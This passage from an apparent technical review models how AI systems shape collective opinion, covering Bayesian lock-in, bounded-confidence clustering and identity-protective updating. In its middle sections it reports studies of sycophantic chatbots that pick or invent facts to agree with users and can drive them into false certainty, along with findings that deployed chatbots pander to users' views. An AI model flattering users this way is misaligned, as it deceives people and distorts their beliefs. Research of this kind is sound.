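$$q_{\text{user}}(t+2)=(t+2)+(N-2)\lambda_1\lambda_2\,t$$

The last term now contains $t$, the private evidence of one user, instead of the original equation's $q_{\text{user}}(t)$. Precision grows linearly no matter how high the trust is, so later observations keep their influence and lock-in disappears.

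Almost all of this protection comes from what users leave out. If only the AI leaves something out, a user's evidence still returns through the beliefs of other users, and the product in the example falls only from 1.44 to 1.43. If only users leave something out, they count their own observations a second time when the AI repeats them, but the repetition doesn't build up. To prevent lock-in in this model, a developer would have to remove the AI's influence from the training data, since hiding each user's own data from the answers they get would hardly help.

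In theory, informed Bayesians can subtract repeated information themselves. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) study people who start with one observation each, know the whole network and remember everything they have heard. If the network has no closed loops of contacts, as when an AI is connected to separate users, they remove the duplicates and agree on the average of all observations. The number of steps this takes equals the length of the longest path between two members, which is two when the users are connected only through the AI.

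From the second step on, each user copies the AI. Complete reliance is the best response for these users but would be the most dangerous one for naive users, so researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of users by measuring reliance alone. Real users do not know how many people an AI has learned from or how independent those people were, so the result is better read as a benchmark than as a description of how people behave.

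Lock-in also depends on continued trust. Users in the lock-in model keep their private evidence separate and recombine it with the AI's answer each round. If both trust weights fell from 0.12 to 0.05 after 50 rounds, the false certainty would shrink by three quarters every two rounds and almost disappear after 20 more rounds. Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations a loss of trust can undo it. People who had forgotten which of their beliefs came from the AI would find it harder to recover.

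### Chatbots that agree with the user

A source can also mislead a Bayesian by choosing what to report. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with whatever its user seems to believe. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that draws its examples from the user's stated hypothesis instead of from the world. A user who treats the examples as unbiased evidence becomes certain of the hypothesis. The average belief across many such users does not change, because someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.2 has a 20% chance of ending up certain that it is true.

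Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people who had to guess the rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of the participants who saw random sequences that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, compared with only 5.9% of those who used an unmodified chatbot, whose confidence rose slightly. The task was abstract and lasted three rounds, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about political or personal beliefs.

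Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model a longer conversation about a question with two possible answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two facts. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the true answer.
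3. The chatbot reports one fact. With a probability equal to its sycophancy rate, it picks the report that most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates by Bayes' theorem.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Users started undecided, and the team counted how often one became at least 99% confident in the false answer at some point. Each report multiplies a naive user's odds by 1.5 in favor of one answer or the other, so reaching 99% confidence in the false answer takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones.

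Naive users assume that the chatbot is impartial. If it is, fewer than 1% of them become certain of something false, because the facts they happen to see are misleading. At full sycophancy, 50% become falsely certain, because nothing they hear depends on the truth and the conversation amplifies whichever opinion gains an early lead. Even a sycophancy rate of 0.1 produces significantly more false certainty than an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It did less harm than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, which suggests that the feedback between opinion and answer contributes to the harm, in addition to the false information.

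#### A chatbot that never lies

A ban on invented facts reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the truthful chatbot in the simulations can still choose which of its two facts to mention. Each fact has a 40% chance of supporting the false answer, so 64% of the time at least one of them does, and a fully sycophantic chatbot can give a user who states the false opinion a true fact supporting that opinion.

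This creates a tipping point when a naive user's belief in the true answer falls below about 0.29. From then on, the next report is more likely to mislead the user than to correct them, even though every report is true. With these settings, a fully sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts has about a 15% long-run chance of making the user certain of a false answer, compared with 50% for one that can invent facts. The 15% figure depends on the number of facts, since a chatbot with more facts to choose from would nearly always find one that suits the user.

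#### A user who expects sycophancy

Informed users in these simulations know how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports, but not how often it is sycophantic. They start by treating all sycophancy rates as equally likely, then estimate the rate and the answer to the question together. Far fewer of them become falsely certain, though the number is still significantly above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5. At higher rates, users infer from the constant agreement that the chatbot is sycophantic and stop learning from it.

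A chatbot restricted to true facts puts informed users at risk at rates of 0.2 and above, and it misleads them more often than a chatbot that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing false ones.

Bayes' theorem limits the size of the effect on informed users. People who start at 50% and have a correct model of the source can reach 99% confidence in a false answer in at most one case in 99. For informed users, this limit applies to the average over all the sycophancy rates they considered possible, so they can exceed it at some rates only if they stay below it at others. The limit does not apply to naive users. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" therefore covers two very different risks, up to 50% for naive users and around 1% or less for informed users. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining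 increase for informed users can be small, but reply that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

Their model follows one person and keeps the sycophancy rate fixed, so it doesn't include retraining. Some evidence supports its picture of the conversation. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages to 19 users who reported psychological harm. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted such conversations better than one with influence in only one direction. Since these users were selected because they had reported harm, the logs can't show how common such harm is.

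#### Sycophancy that leaves people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach a more reassuring result with another Bayesian model. The AI in their model has useful information about the best decision but shifts its answer towards the user's initial leaning by an amount $\beta$, which here measures sycophancy instead of reliance. Users who expect a shift of that size subtract it and learn as much as they would from a neutral AI.

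The two-camp example shows what happens when they do not. Suppose the neutral answer is 0.5 and people give the AI's answer a weight of 0.2. If they expect a shift of $\hat\beta$, the gap between the camps after one answer is

$$0.48+0.4\,(\beta-\hat\beta)$$

Informed users, for whom $\hat\beta=\beta$, end up 0.48 apart. For naive users, who expect no shift, the gap exceeds its original 0.6 only if $\beta$ is above 0.3. At 0.3, the AI's answers match each camp's own opinion, so nobody moves. In this model, a sycophantic AI widens the gap only if its answers are more extreme than the users' opinions.

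The results differ from those in the simulations of Chandra and colleagues because the AI communicates something different. An answer of 0.8 gives someone whose belief is already at 0.8 no reason to change it, but a fact that supports their view gives them a reason to become more confident.

In an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. A chatbot instructed to be even more sycophantic brought them together less, but did not leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chatbot. Frequent AI users converged more than occasional ones, as one would expect if people learn from experience to discount flattery. The experiment measured decisions after conversations of about three minutes, so it provides little evidence about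 the long exchanges in the harm cases.

Real users also err in the other direction, following AI less than an informed Bayesian would. According to *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026), users often did not follow a strong AI signal about whether news stories were credible, though fully calibrated Bayesians would all have done so.

### Rational polarization

The idea that careful reasoners' beliefs can diverge predates chatbots. Chandra and colleagues place their model in a line of research that includes *Belief polarization is not always irrational* by Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) and *Rational polarization* by Dorst (2023). This research broadly shows that polarization and echo chambers can arise without anyone reasoning badly.

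Different beliefs about a source are enough to produce the effect. Suppose the numbers in the two-camp example are probabilities that a statement is true, and a shared AI answers that it is. The camp at 0.8 thinks the AI is right 80% of the time, so its belief rises to 0.94. The camp at 0.2 thinks the AI is biased and right only 30% of the time, so it treats the answer as evidence against the statement and its belief falls to 0.10. This one answer widens the gap between the camps from 0.6 to 0.84.

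An outside observer might describe this as identity-protective updating or repulsive influence. The observer could tell the difference if the AI instead said that the statement is false, because these Bayesians would then move towards each other, while people who simply reject whatever threatens their side would not.

Network structure can have a similar effect. In *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers*, Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) simulated Bayesian agents who make no reasoning errors and found that they can still form closed groups of like-minded agents, more so in larger networks. Truthful broadcasts to everyone reduced the echo chambers without eliminating them, and worked better on agents who had joined recently. The Bayesians in the model by Mossel and colleagues always agree in the end, but they know the entire network and can correct for it.

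A population can also agree on a wrong interpretation of the evidence. In the model of *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026), people learn from each other how to interpret what they observe. When the truth is the same for everyone, they settle on whichever hypothesis best fits the data under their shared interpretation. If that interpretation is wrong, more data will not necessarily correct their beliefs.

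### The two camps with Bayesian users

In the two-camp example, suppose 100 people each start with a precision of 4. The table shows what happens under four assumptions about what the AI's constant answer of 0.5 represents.

| What people assume about the answer | Gap after round 1 | Gap after round 10 | Long-run gap | Precision after round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence each time, worth a quarter of their current precision | 0.48 | 0.064 | 0 | 37 |
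| New evidence each time, with a precision of 1 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0 | 14 |
| The same evidence repeated, with a precision of 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 5 |
| The average of 100 independent estimates, including their own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The first assumption reproduces plain averaging exactly, and the third reproduces anchored averaging, so a modeller who observed only opinions could not tell these Bayesians from people who follow an averaging rule. Their certainty differs, however, because people who treat each answer as new evidence become increasingly confident even though nobody has learned anything new since the first round.

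The fourth assumption is correct if the original opinions were independent estimates of the same quantity. If each camp had copied its opinions from a different newspaper, there would be only two independent estimates, and a precision of 400 would be far too high. The informed Bayesian therefore needs to know how the original opinions were formed, as well as the right formula.

A personal AI can widen the gap between the camps instead of narrowing it. Suppose again that the numbers are probabilities, and that everyone talks to their own fully sycophantic chatbot, like those Chandra and colleagues simulate. Nearly 99% of naive users end up certain of the side they started on, and the average gap grows from 0.6 to about 0.97. Users who knew that their chatbot always agrees would learn nothing from it and keep their original beliefs.

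Everyone in these examples applies Bayes' theorem correctly to what they assume about the source, yet the gap can close, settle at a smaller value, stay the same or grow. To predict which of these will happen, a modeller therefore has to specify what people believe about where the AI's answers come from, as well as assuming that they are Bayesian.

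## Bounded-confidence rules

Under a bounded-confidence rule, people ignore any answer that differs from their own view by more than their confidence bound, whereas under the averaging rules they respond to every answer they hear. An AI can therefore influence only people whose views are already close to its answer. *Persuasion dynamics* gives the usual justification for the rule, which is that people with very different opinions do not bother to discuss them.

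### Two versions of the rule

In the Hegselmann-Krause model, from 2002, everyone updates at the same time. Each person adopts the average opinion of all the people within the bound, including themselves:

$$p_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in N_i(t)}p_j(t),\qquad N_i(t)=\{j:\ |p_i(t)-p_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the confidence bound and $N_i(t)$ is the set of people whom person $i$ listens to in round $t$. The rule is plain averaging, except that the weights change as opinions move.

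In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, from 2000, two people meet at random. If their opinions differ by no more than $\varepsilon$, each moves a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other:

$$p_i(t+1)=p_i(t)+\mu\,[p_j(t)-p_i(t)],\qquad p_j(t+1)=p_j(t)+\mu\,[p_i(t)-p_j(t)]$$

If they are further apart, neither moves. The fraction $\mu$ is usually at most 0.5, the value at which both people move to the midpoint between their opinions. The first model resembles a group discussion, and the second resembles a series of private conversations.

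### How clusters form and freeze

Suppose six people hold the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the bound is 0.2. Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule, the people at the two ends move inwards first, because they have a neighbour on only one side. After four rounds, the six opinions are about 0.23, 0.29, 0.42, 0.58, 0.71 and 0.77. The middle two are still within the bound, so they continue to influence each other.

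In the fifth round this contact ends. The person at 0.23 has come within 0.2 of the person at 0.42 and pulls them down to 0.38. The same thing happens in reverse on the other side, which leaves a gap of 0.24 in the middle, wider than the bound. One round later there are two groups of three, at 0.33 and 0.67, and nobody hears anyone they disagree with. If the six had kept listening to their original neighbours, plain averaging would have brought them all to 0.5.

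Opinions in larger populations stop moving in the same way. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) explains that in the Hegselmann-Krause model this always happens after a finite number of rounds, and that the final clusters are more than one confidence bound apart.

### How many clusters to expect

On an opinion scale of length 1, the Deffuant-Weisbuch model ends with roughly $1/(2\varepsilon)$ clusters, where $\varepsilon$ is the confidence bound, according to the survey *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (Noorazar, 2020). Each cluster attracts people from up to about $\varepsilon$ on either side, so it takes up about $2\varepsilon$ of the scale. A bound of 0.1 gives about five clusters and a bound of 0.25 gives about two. If the initial opinions cover only a width $w$, *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) gives the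 number as $w/(2\varepsilon)$, rounded down.

The formula assumes that opinions start out evenly spread. With a bound of 0.1, it would predict five clusters for the two-camp example, which has only two because nobody holds the opinions in between.

The estimate also leaves out small groups. For a bound between 0.25 and 0.5, it gives one cluster after rounding down, but Starnini and colleagues report that complete consensus requires a bound above 0.5. Below that, a few people can remain near the ends of the scale, outside the main cluster. Some researchers count even a single person as a cluster, so published counts may not be comparable. *Bounded-Confidence Models of Multidimensional Opinions with Topic-Weighted Discordance* (2025) recommends looking at the size of clusters as well as their number. The effective number of opinions takes both into account.

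The cluster count is different in the Hegselmann-Krause model, which reaches consensus in a large, fully mixed population at a bound of only about 0.2. With a bound of 0.22, people who meet in groups would therefore agree, while people who meet in pairs would end up in about two main clusters. Modellers without evidence about how people meet should run both versions.

In the Deffuant-Weisbuch model, the speed of compromise, $\mu$, also affects the outcome. Starnini and colleagues describe how a small $\mu$ keeps people in intermediate positions for longer, which gives those further out time to join the centre. When $\mu$ is large, the intermediate positions empty sooner and more people remain at the extremes.

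Widening the bound can increase the number of clusters. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in the bound turns a consensus into five clusters. The wider bound can draw the people between two groups into one of them too early, leaving nobody to connect the two. A modeller who tests only bounds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 could easily miss such a case.

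### The two camps and a bound of 0.3

In the two-camp example, the AI answers 0.5, which is 0.3 away from everyone's opinion. With a bound of 0.25, both camps ignore the answer and the gap between them stays at 0.6, but with a bound of 0.35, everyone listens and the gap shrinks just as it does under plain averaging. As it shrinks, people's opinions get closer to the AI's answer, so they never stop listening and the gap vanishes in the long run.

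Nobody has measured the bound for a typical question put to an AI, and a difference of 0.1 in the bound reverses the prediction. Better data on reliance would not settle the prediction, because reliance affects only how fast the gap closes once people listen. If people's bounds differ, some members of each camp would move and others would stay. An experiment to measure the bound would have to vary how far the AI's answer is from people's opinions.

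The frozen result also depends on the camps being the same size. Suppose 70% of people are at 0.2 and 30% at 0.8, and the bound is 0.25. The AI's first answer is 0.38. The larger camp is only 0.18 away and moves towards it, while the smaller camp is 0.42 away and ignores it. What happens next depends on retraining:

- If the AI is frozen at its first answer, the larger camp settles at 0.38 and the gap at 0.42.
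- If the developer retrains the AI, its answer rises as the larger camp moves, which draws that camp up further. In the tenth round, the AI's answer comes within 0.25 of the smaller camp, which begins to listen. Everyone ends up at about 0.56.

The loop causes the difference between these two runs, an effect that could not appear with equal camps. The consensus is also closer to the smaller camp's starting point than to the larger camp's, because the smaller camp did not move for nine rounds while the larger one did. With this bound, the gap closes whenever the larger camp contains more than about 58% of the population.

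### What an AI can do between clusters

A shared AI can connect clusters of people who no longer influence each other, because the average opinion it reports may lie between them. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) simulates this with 500 people and an AI that reports the community's average opinion in each round. The initial opinions are spread evenly, and the confidence bounds range from 0.02 to 0.16.

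The outcome depends mainly on whether the bound applies to the AI as well as to other people. If everyone gives weight to the AI's answer regardless of distance, all opinions converge, even when that weight is only 0.01. At that weight, the gap between two clusters that start 0.6 apart shrinks by 1% per round, so after about 200 rounds they are within a bound of 0.08 and merge. If people listen to the AI only when its answer is within their bound, separate clusters usually survive. The exceptions occur when the AI's weight is low and the bound is fairly wide. Rodrigo suggests that the slow pull then gives groups time to merge, much as a small $\mu$ does in the Deffuant-Weisbuch model.

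Rodrigo also adds a true value of 0.8, which some people can partly observe. Without an AI, giving more weight to the truth can make the population more divided, because the informed people move toward it too quickly and leave the others behind. An AI that everyone listens to connects the two groups. Even if only 5% of people have access to the truth, everyone reaches it as long as they give the AI enough weight. But if everyone has access to the truth, the AI can delay agreement on it by first drawing people to the average opinion.

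Training the AI only on the informed people made its answers accurate but hardly changed how close the population came to the truth. For a developer in this model, whether people listen to the AI matters more than whose opinions it learns from.

Tomašev and colleagues propose adding a confidence bound to their model of AI assistants and evolving values, and expect it could help a population stay diverse. Their formula applies the bound only to influence between people. Rodrigo's results suggest that a shared source not subject to the bound could undo this effect.

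An AI cannot bridge the two camps if it gives a popular answer instead of an average one. *Ordinal Hegselmann-Krause Systems* (2026) studies people who adopt the median or a similarly ranked opinion, so they only adopt opinions that somebody already holds. An AI that worked this way would answer 0.2 or 0.8 in the two-camp example. One camp would already agree with it, and the other would be 0.6 away, which is too far even with a bound of 0.35, so the gap would remain.

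A personal AI can keep the camps apart by answering each one separately. *AI Pandering* tested ChatGPT and Grok with simulated users who had different political personas. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), Jiang, Guo and colleagues studied 266 people discussing 50 controversial topics with chatbots. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbots' answers shifted more, narrowing the gap between person and chatbot. Personalization increased both shifts.

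Under bounded confidence, an AI that moves part of the way towards its user can be more persuasive than a neutral one. Suppose its answer lies a third of the way from the mean to the user's opinion. It then gives the lower camp 0.4 and the upper camp 0.6, each 0.2 away from that camp's opinion. People with a bound of 0.25 now listen, and the gap between the camps falls to 0.14 after ten rounds. An AI that moves all the way to the user's opinion has no effect, like the perfectly predictive platform when people ignore each other.

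| How the AI answers, with equal camps | Long-run gap, bound 0.25 | Long-run gap, bound 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean opinion, and the bound applies to the AI | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mean opinion, and people listen at any distance | 0 | 0 |
| A third of the way from the mean to the user | 0 | 0 |
| The user's own opinion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Algorithms that choose whom people talk to can also keep clusters apart. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (2018) models an algorithm that favours contact between like-minded people. A stronger preference produces more clusters, and a population that starts out fragmented ends up more fragmented. Without a confidence bound, people still move towards consensus, but too slowly to reach it in practice.

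### An early model with a fixed AI opinion

*Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Hegselmann-Krause model to include three kinds of people. Non-users listen only to other people, partial users also listen to the AI if its opinion is within their bound, and full users adopt the AI's opinion outright. The model also includes stubbornness, differences in authority and random outside events. Opinions range from -1 to 1, so a bound of 0.4 corresponds to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

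Li and colleagues simulated 7,986 combinations of the bound, the AI's opinion and the shares of the three groups, running each 100 times. The standard deviation of final opinions averaged 0.370 when everyone was a partial user, 0.267 when nobody used the AI and 0 when everyone was a full user. They conclude that partial use increases the diversity of opinion by 38.6%, and that diversity is greatest when non-users, partial users and full users are in a ratio of roughly 4:12:1.

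These results do not carry over easily to the feedback loop. Li and colleagues keep the AI's opinion fixed because they assume that individual users have a negligible effect on it. The averages also include AIs with opinions from -1 to 1. In the benchmark simulations, opinions varied least when the AI's opinion was 0, the average of the initial opinions, so much of the extra diversity may come from AIs whose opinions are far from the population's average. An AI retrained on what everyone says would start close to that average. The zero for full users follows from the assumption that they all copy the same answer.

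The 4:12:1 ratio has even weaker support. It matches the average settings that produced the most clusters, where the confidence bound was 0. At that bound, non-users and partial users ignore anyone who disagrees with them, so both groups behave identically in the equations. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer 12 partial users for every 4 non-users over the reverse.

### Noise

Real opinions also change for reasons that a model leaves out, and small random changes can make the clusters merge. *Diffusing opinions in bounded confidence processes* (2010) adds random drift to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model. Clusters move around until they are close enough to interact and merge, leaving a single large cluster after a very long time. *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics* (2015) proves that in the Hegselmann-Krause model, opinions also come together and stay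 close, though they keep fluctuating. This holds for any starting opinions and any bound, provided the noise is no larger than half the bound.

Other kinds of noise can preserve the clusters. *The noisy Hegselmann-Krause model for opinion dynamics* (2013) shows that small random jumps in opinion lead to a single cluster, whereas large jumps can produce a stable pattern of several clusters. A modeller therefore has to specify whether people's opinions drift a little or sometimes change completely.

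The time this takes also matters. In the two-camp example with a bound of 0.25, suppose each person's opinion changes by a random amount of up to 0.02 in either direction in each round. The AI begins to attract someone at 0.2 once they drift to 0.25, which takes just under 200 rounds on average. That is nearly 50 years if the developer retrains the AI four times a year. A simulation would show two fairly stable camps after 20 rounds and near-consensus after 2,000. Plotting the clusters' positions over time shows whether they have stopped moving.

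### A gradual cut-off

A sharp bound implies that people take an answer 0.24 away fully into account and completely ignore one 0.26 away. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) describes a smoother alternative, in which the weight of an opinion at distance $d$ is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{k(d^2-\varepsilon^2)}}$$

The parameter $k$ sets how steep the cut-off is. A very large $k$ gives a nearly sharp bound, and a small $k$ gives nearly the same weight at every distance, as in plain averaging.

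In the two-camp example with $\varepsilon=0.25$ and $k=100$, people initially give the AI's answer 6% of its full weight. This moves them slightly closer to that answer, which increases its weight in the next round. The gap between the camps falls to 0.27 after ten rounds and then to zero, whereas with a sharp bound it would have stayed at 0.6. With $k=500$, the initial weight is about one millionth of its full value, and the gap takes more than 50,000 rounds to close.

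Any gradual cut-off of this form eventually merges the two camps, but only a fairly gentle one does so in a realistic time. If a modeller replaces the sharp bound with a gentle cut-off and the camps merge within the period of interest, the fragmentation was an artefact of the sharp bound.

### Bounds that change with experience

*Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* (Li, Luo and Porter, 2023) gives each pair of people their own confidence bound, which widens each time the two compromise and narrows each time they fail to. On a variety of networks, adaptive bounds led to fewer major opinion clusters than a fixed bound, but opinions took longer to settle.

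Even with this change, if people apply the same rule to the AI, the camps in the two-camp example still freeze when the initial bound is below 0.3 and merge when it is above. People who start with a bound of 0.25 ignore the AI's answers and become less open with each one, while people who start at 0.35 become more open with each answer.

### Who is connected to whom

Limiting people to a network of contacts can make consensus easier. Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021), in *The bridges to consensus*, simulated the Hegselmann-Krause model and found that consensus required a confidence bound of about 0.193 when everyone can hear everyone. The required bound was 0.055 on a square grid where each person has 20 contacts, and it appeared to approach zero on very large random networks. Networks slow the process, and people who link distant clusters can bring them together over many rounds.

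Earlier work had suggested the opposite, with a threshold of 0.5 on networks where the number of contacts stays limited. That work required everyone to agree, whereas Schawe and colleagues count it as consensus when one cluster contains most of the population. Both results hold, so a modeller should report both the size of the largest cluster and the probability of complete agreement. *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (2025) finds that, when confidence bounds are low, adding connections can bring fragmentation back.

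*Continuous-time Discontinuous Equations in Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics* (2010) calls a final state robust if adding one person cannot reduce the number of clusters. Two clusters of equal size are robust only if they are more than two bounds apart, so that nobody can hear both. The two camps are robust with a bound of 0.25 but not with a bound of 0.35. With the larger bound, if there is no AI and each camp has 50 people who follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule, one extra person at 0.5 brings the camps within 0.35 of each other after 28 rounds. If the camps have 60 and 40 people, however, the newcomer moves to 0.44 in the first round and loses contact with the smaller camp.

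### How to measure distance

When beliefs are probabilities, equal distances between them may not matter equally. *Bounded Confidence Opinion Dynamics in a Social Network of Bayesian Decision Makers* (Varshney, 2013) measures the distance between two beliefs by how much worse a person's decisions would be if they used one instead of the other. People still form clusters, but the number of clusters depends on how informative the evidence is. Very weak and very strong evidence both produce a single cluster, and evidence of intermediate strength produces the most clusters. With the ordinary distance, the number of clusters would not depend on the strength of the evidence.

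## Identity-protective and repulsive rules

Under bounded confidence, people ignore an answer that is too far from their own view. Many accounts of political polarization assume a stronger reaction, in which people resist an unwelcome answer or come away more convinced that they were right. Terms such as "backfire", "backlash" and "motivated reasoning" cover at least three mechanisms:

- Identity-protective updating: people give less weight to evidence that threatens their group's view.
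- Biased assimilation: people who hear evidence on both sides give more weight to the evidence for their own side.
- Repulsive influence: people move away from the source's opinion.

Modellers often merge identity-protective and repulsive rules. A shared AI that answers with the average opinion can drive two camps further apart only if people update their beliefs through biased assimilation or repulsion.

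### Discounting evidence that threatens the group

The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed the best-known account of identity-protective cognition. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* starts from Bayes' theorem in its odds form, where a person multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours a statement. In politically motivated reasoning, the person's political predisposition affects the likelihood ratio. A simple formula for this is

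$$O(t+1)=O(t)\times L^{d}$$

Here $O$ is the person's odds that the statement is true and $L$ is the likelihood ratio that an impartial person would use. The weight $d$ is 1 for evidence that fits the group's view and between 0 and 1 for evidence that threatens it. At $d=0$ the person ignores threatening evidence, but no value in this range makes them update in the direction opposite to the evidence.

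The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* distinguishes identity-protective updating from confirmation bias, in which people judge evidence by what they already believe. Someone whose prior beliefs only partly affect their judgement of evidence will still form more accurate beliefs eventually, though more slowly. The difference matters for a modeller when a person disagrees with their own group. Suppose a member of the upper camp's belief in a statement has drifted down to 0.4. Under confirmation bias they favour evidence against the statement, while under identity-protective updating they still favour evidence for it.

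In the two-camp example, the AI's answer of 0.5 threatens both camps. If people give it half their usual weight, reliance falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the gap shrinks by 10% a round instead of 20%. If they give it no weight, the gap stays at 0.6. Discounting can't widen the gap as long as the answer lies between the camps.

The result changes if the AI supplies arguments instead of a single position. Suppose it offers two equally strong arguments in each round, one that doubles an impartial person's odds and one that halves them, so that this person ends up where they started. In the first round, people who apply $d=0.5$ to the argument against their side move from 0.8 to 0.85 in the upper camp and from 0.2 to 0.15 in the lower one. After ten rounds of new arguments, the gap between the camps is 0.98. A chatbot that lists the points for and against could therefore polarize people, while one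 that gives a single middle answer would slowly bring the same people together.

Even one-sided evidence can widen the gap for a while. If an argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 favours the statement, the upper camp accepts it and moves to 0.94, while the lower camp applies $d=0.25$ and moves to 0.26. Both camps have moved toward the statement, but the gap has grown to 0.68. A wider gap in an experiment is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone moved away from the message.

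The same caution applies to evidence about how far apart groups already are. Kahan (2017), in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, argues that on issues that provoke identity-protective reasoning, the people best at avoiding misconceptions of science are also the most polarized. That fits a model in which skilled reasoners are better at finding fault with threatening evidence. But a modeller cannot infer from it which way such a person would move after hearing an AI's answer.

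### Counting mixed evidence in one's own favour

In a well-known experiment from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this finding into an updating rule. For a person who hears only an AI with answer $a$, it is

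$$p(t+1)=\frac{w\,p(t)+p(t)^{b}\,a}{w+p(t)^{b}\,a+(1-p(t))^{b}\,(1-a)}$$

The rule treats an answer of 0.5 as half support for the statement and half opposition to it. A person with current opinion $p$ multiplies the support by $p^b$ and the opposition by $(1-p)^b$, where $b$ is the strength of the bias. Someone at 0.8 gives support four times as much weight as opposition when $b=1$, and sixteen times as much when $b=2$. The person's current opinion has weight $w$. When $b=0$, the rule is plain averaging, and $w=4$ corresponds to a reliance of 0.2.

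Dandekar and colleagues prove that when a source never changes its answer, everyone approaches the same intermediate opinion if $b$ is below 1. If $b$ is above 1, that opinion becomes a tipping point, and people on either side of it move to opposite extremes. In the two-camp example, the retrained AI keeps answering 0.5, so the theorem applies with a tipping point of 0.5.

A bias above 1 does not always polarize people. The tipping point depends on the AI's answer, so a sufficiently one-sided answer can overcome the bias even in people who start out on the other side. At $b=2$, the tipping point is $1-a$, where $a$ is the AI's answer. If an AI consistently answers 0.9, the tipping point is 0.1, and both camps are above it, so both eventually move to 1.

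Conversation between people makes polarization more likely. In another theorem by Dandekar and colleagues, two equally large groups start on opposite sides of the midpoint, and people give no weight to their own current opinion except through the bias $b$. If contact within a group is three times as likely as contact between groups, the population reaches consensus when $b$ is below 0.5, settles into stable disagreement when it is between 0.5 and 1, and moves to the extremes when it is 1 or more. At $b=1$, an AI that always answers 0.5 leaves the groups where they are, but like-minded contacts push them to the extremes. Dandekar and colleagues also prove that plain averaging can't increase their measure of disagreement between contacts, however strongly people prefer their own group.

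The evidence for biased assimilation is weaker than its popularity in models suggests. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the death-penalty experiment with updated versions of the original materials and more combinations of evidence. Each participant read two reports that supported deterrence, two that opposed it, or a mixed or inconclusive pair. The study had 686 participants, according to a correction in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both moved in the direction of the evidence. In both groups, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after two supporting reports than after two opposing ones. Mixed reports did not significantly increase the spread of opinion compared with inconclusive ones.

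The meaning of "biased assimilation" also varies between papers. *Opinion dynamics with backfire effect and biased assimilation* (Chen, Tsaparas and colleagues, 2021) uses it for a tendency to adopt opinions similar to one's own, which is closer to bounded confidence, and adds a separate backfire effect that makes opinions more extreme. A parameter taken from one of these papers would measure something different in the other's formula.

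### Moving away from the source

Repulsive influence reverses the direction of updating. In the usual version, people move towards an opinion within a distance $\varepsilon$ and away from anything further off:

$$p(t+1)=\begin{cases}p(t)+\mu\,[a-p(t)] & \text{if } |a-p(t)|\le\varepsilon\\[2pt] p(t)-\mu\,[a-p(t)] & \text{if } |a-p(t)|>\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

If the updated opinion falls outside the scale, the model sets it to 0 or 1. Starnini and colleagues note that repulsion typically starts only when the distance between opinions exceeds a threshold, as in Jager and Amblard's 2005 model. In other versions, a negative relationship with the source causes repulsion at any distance.

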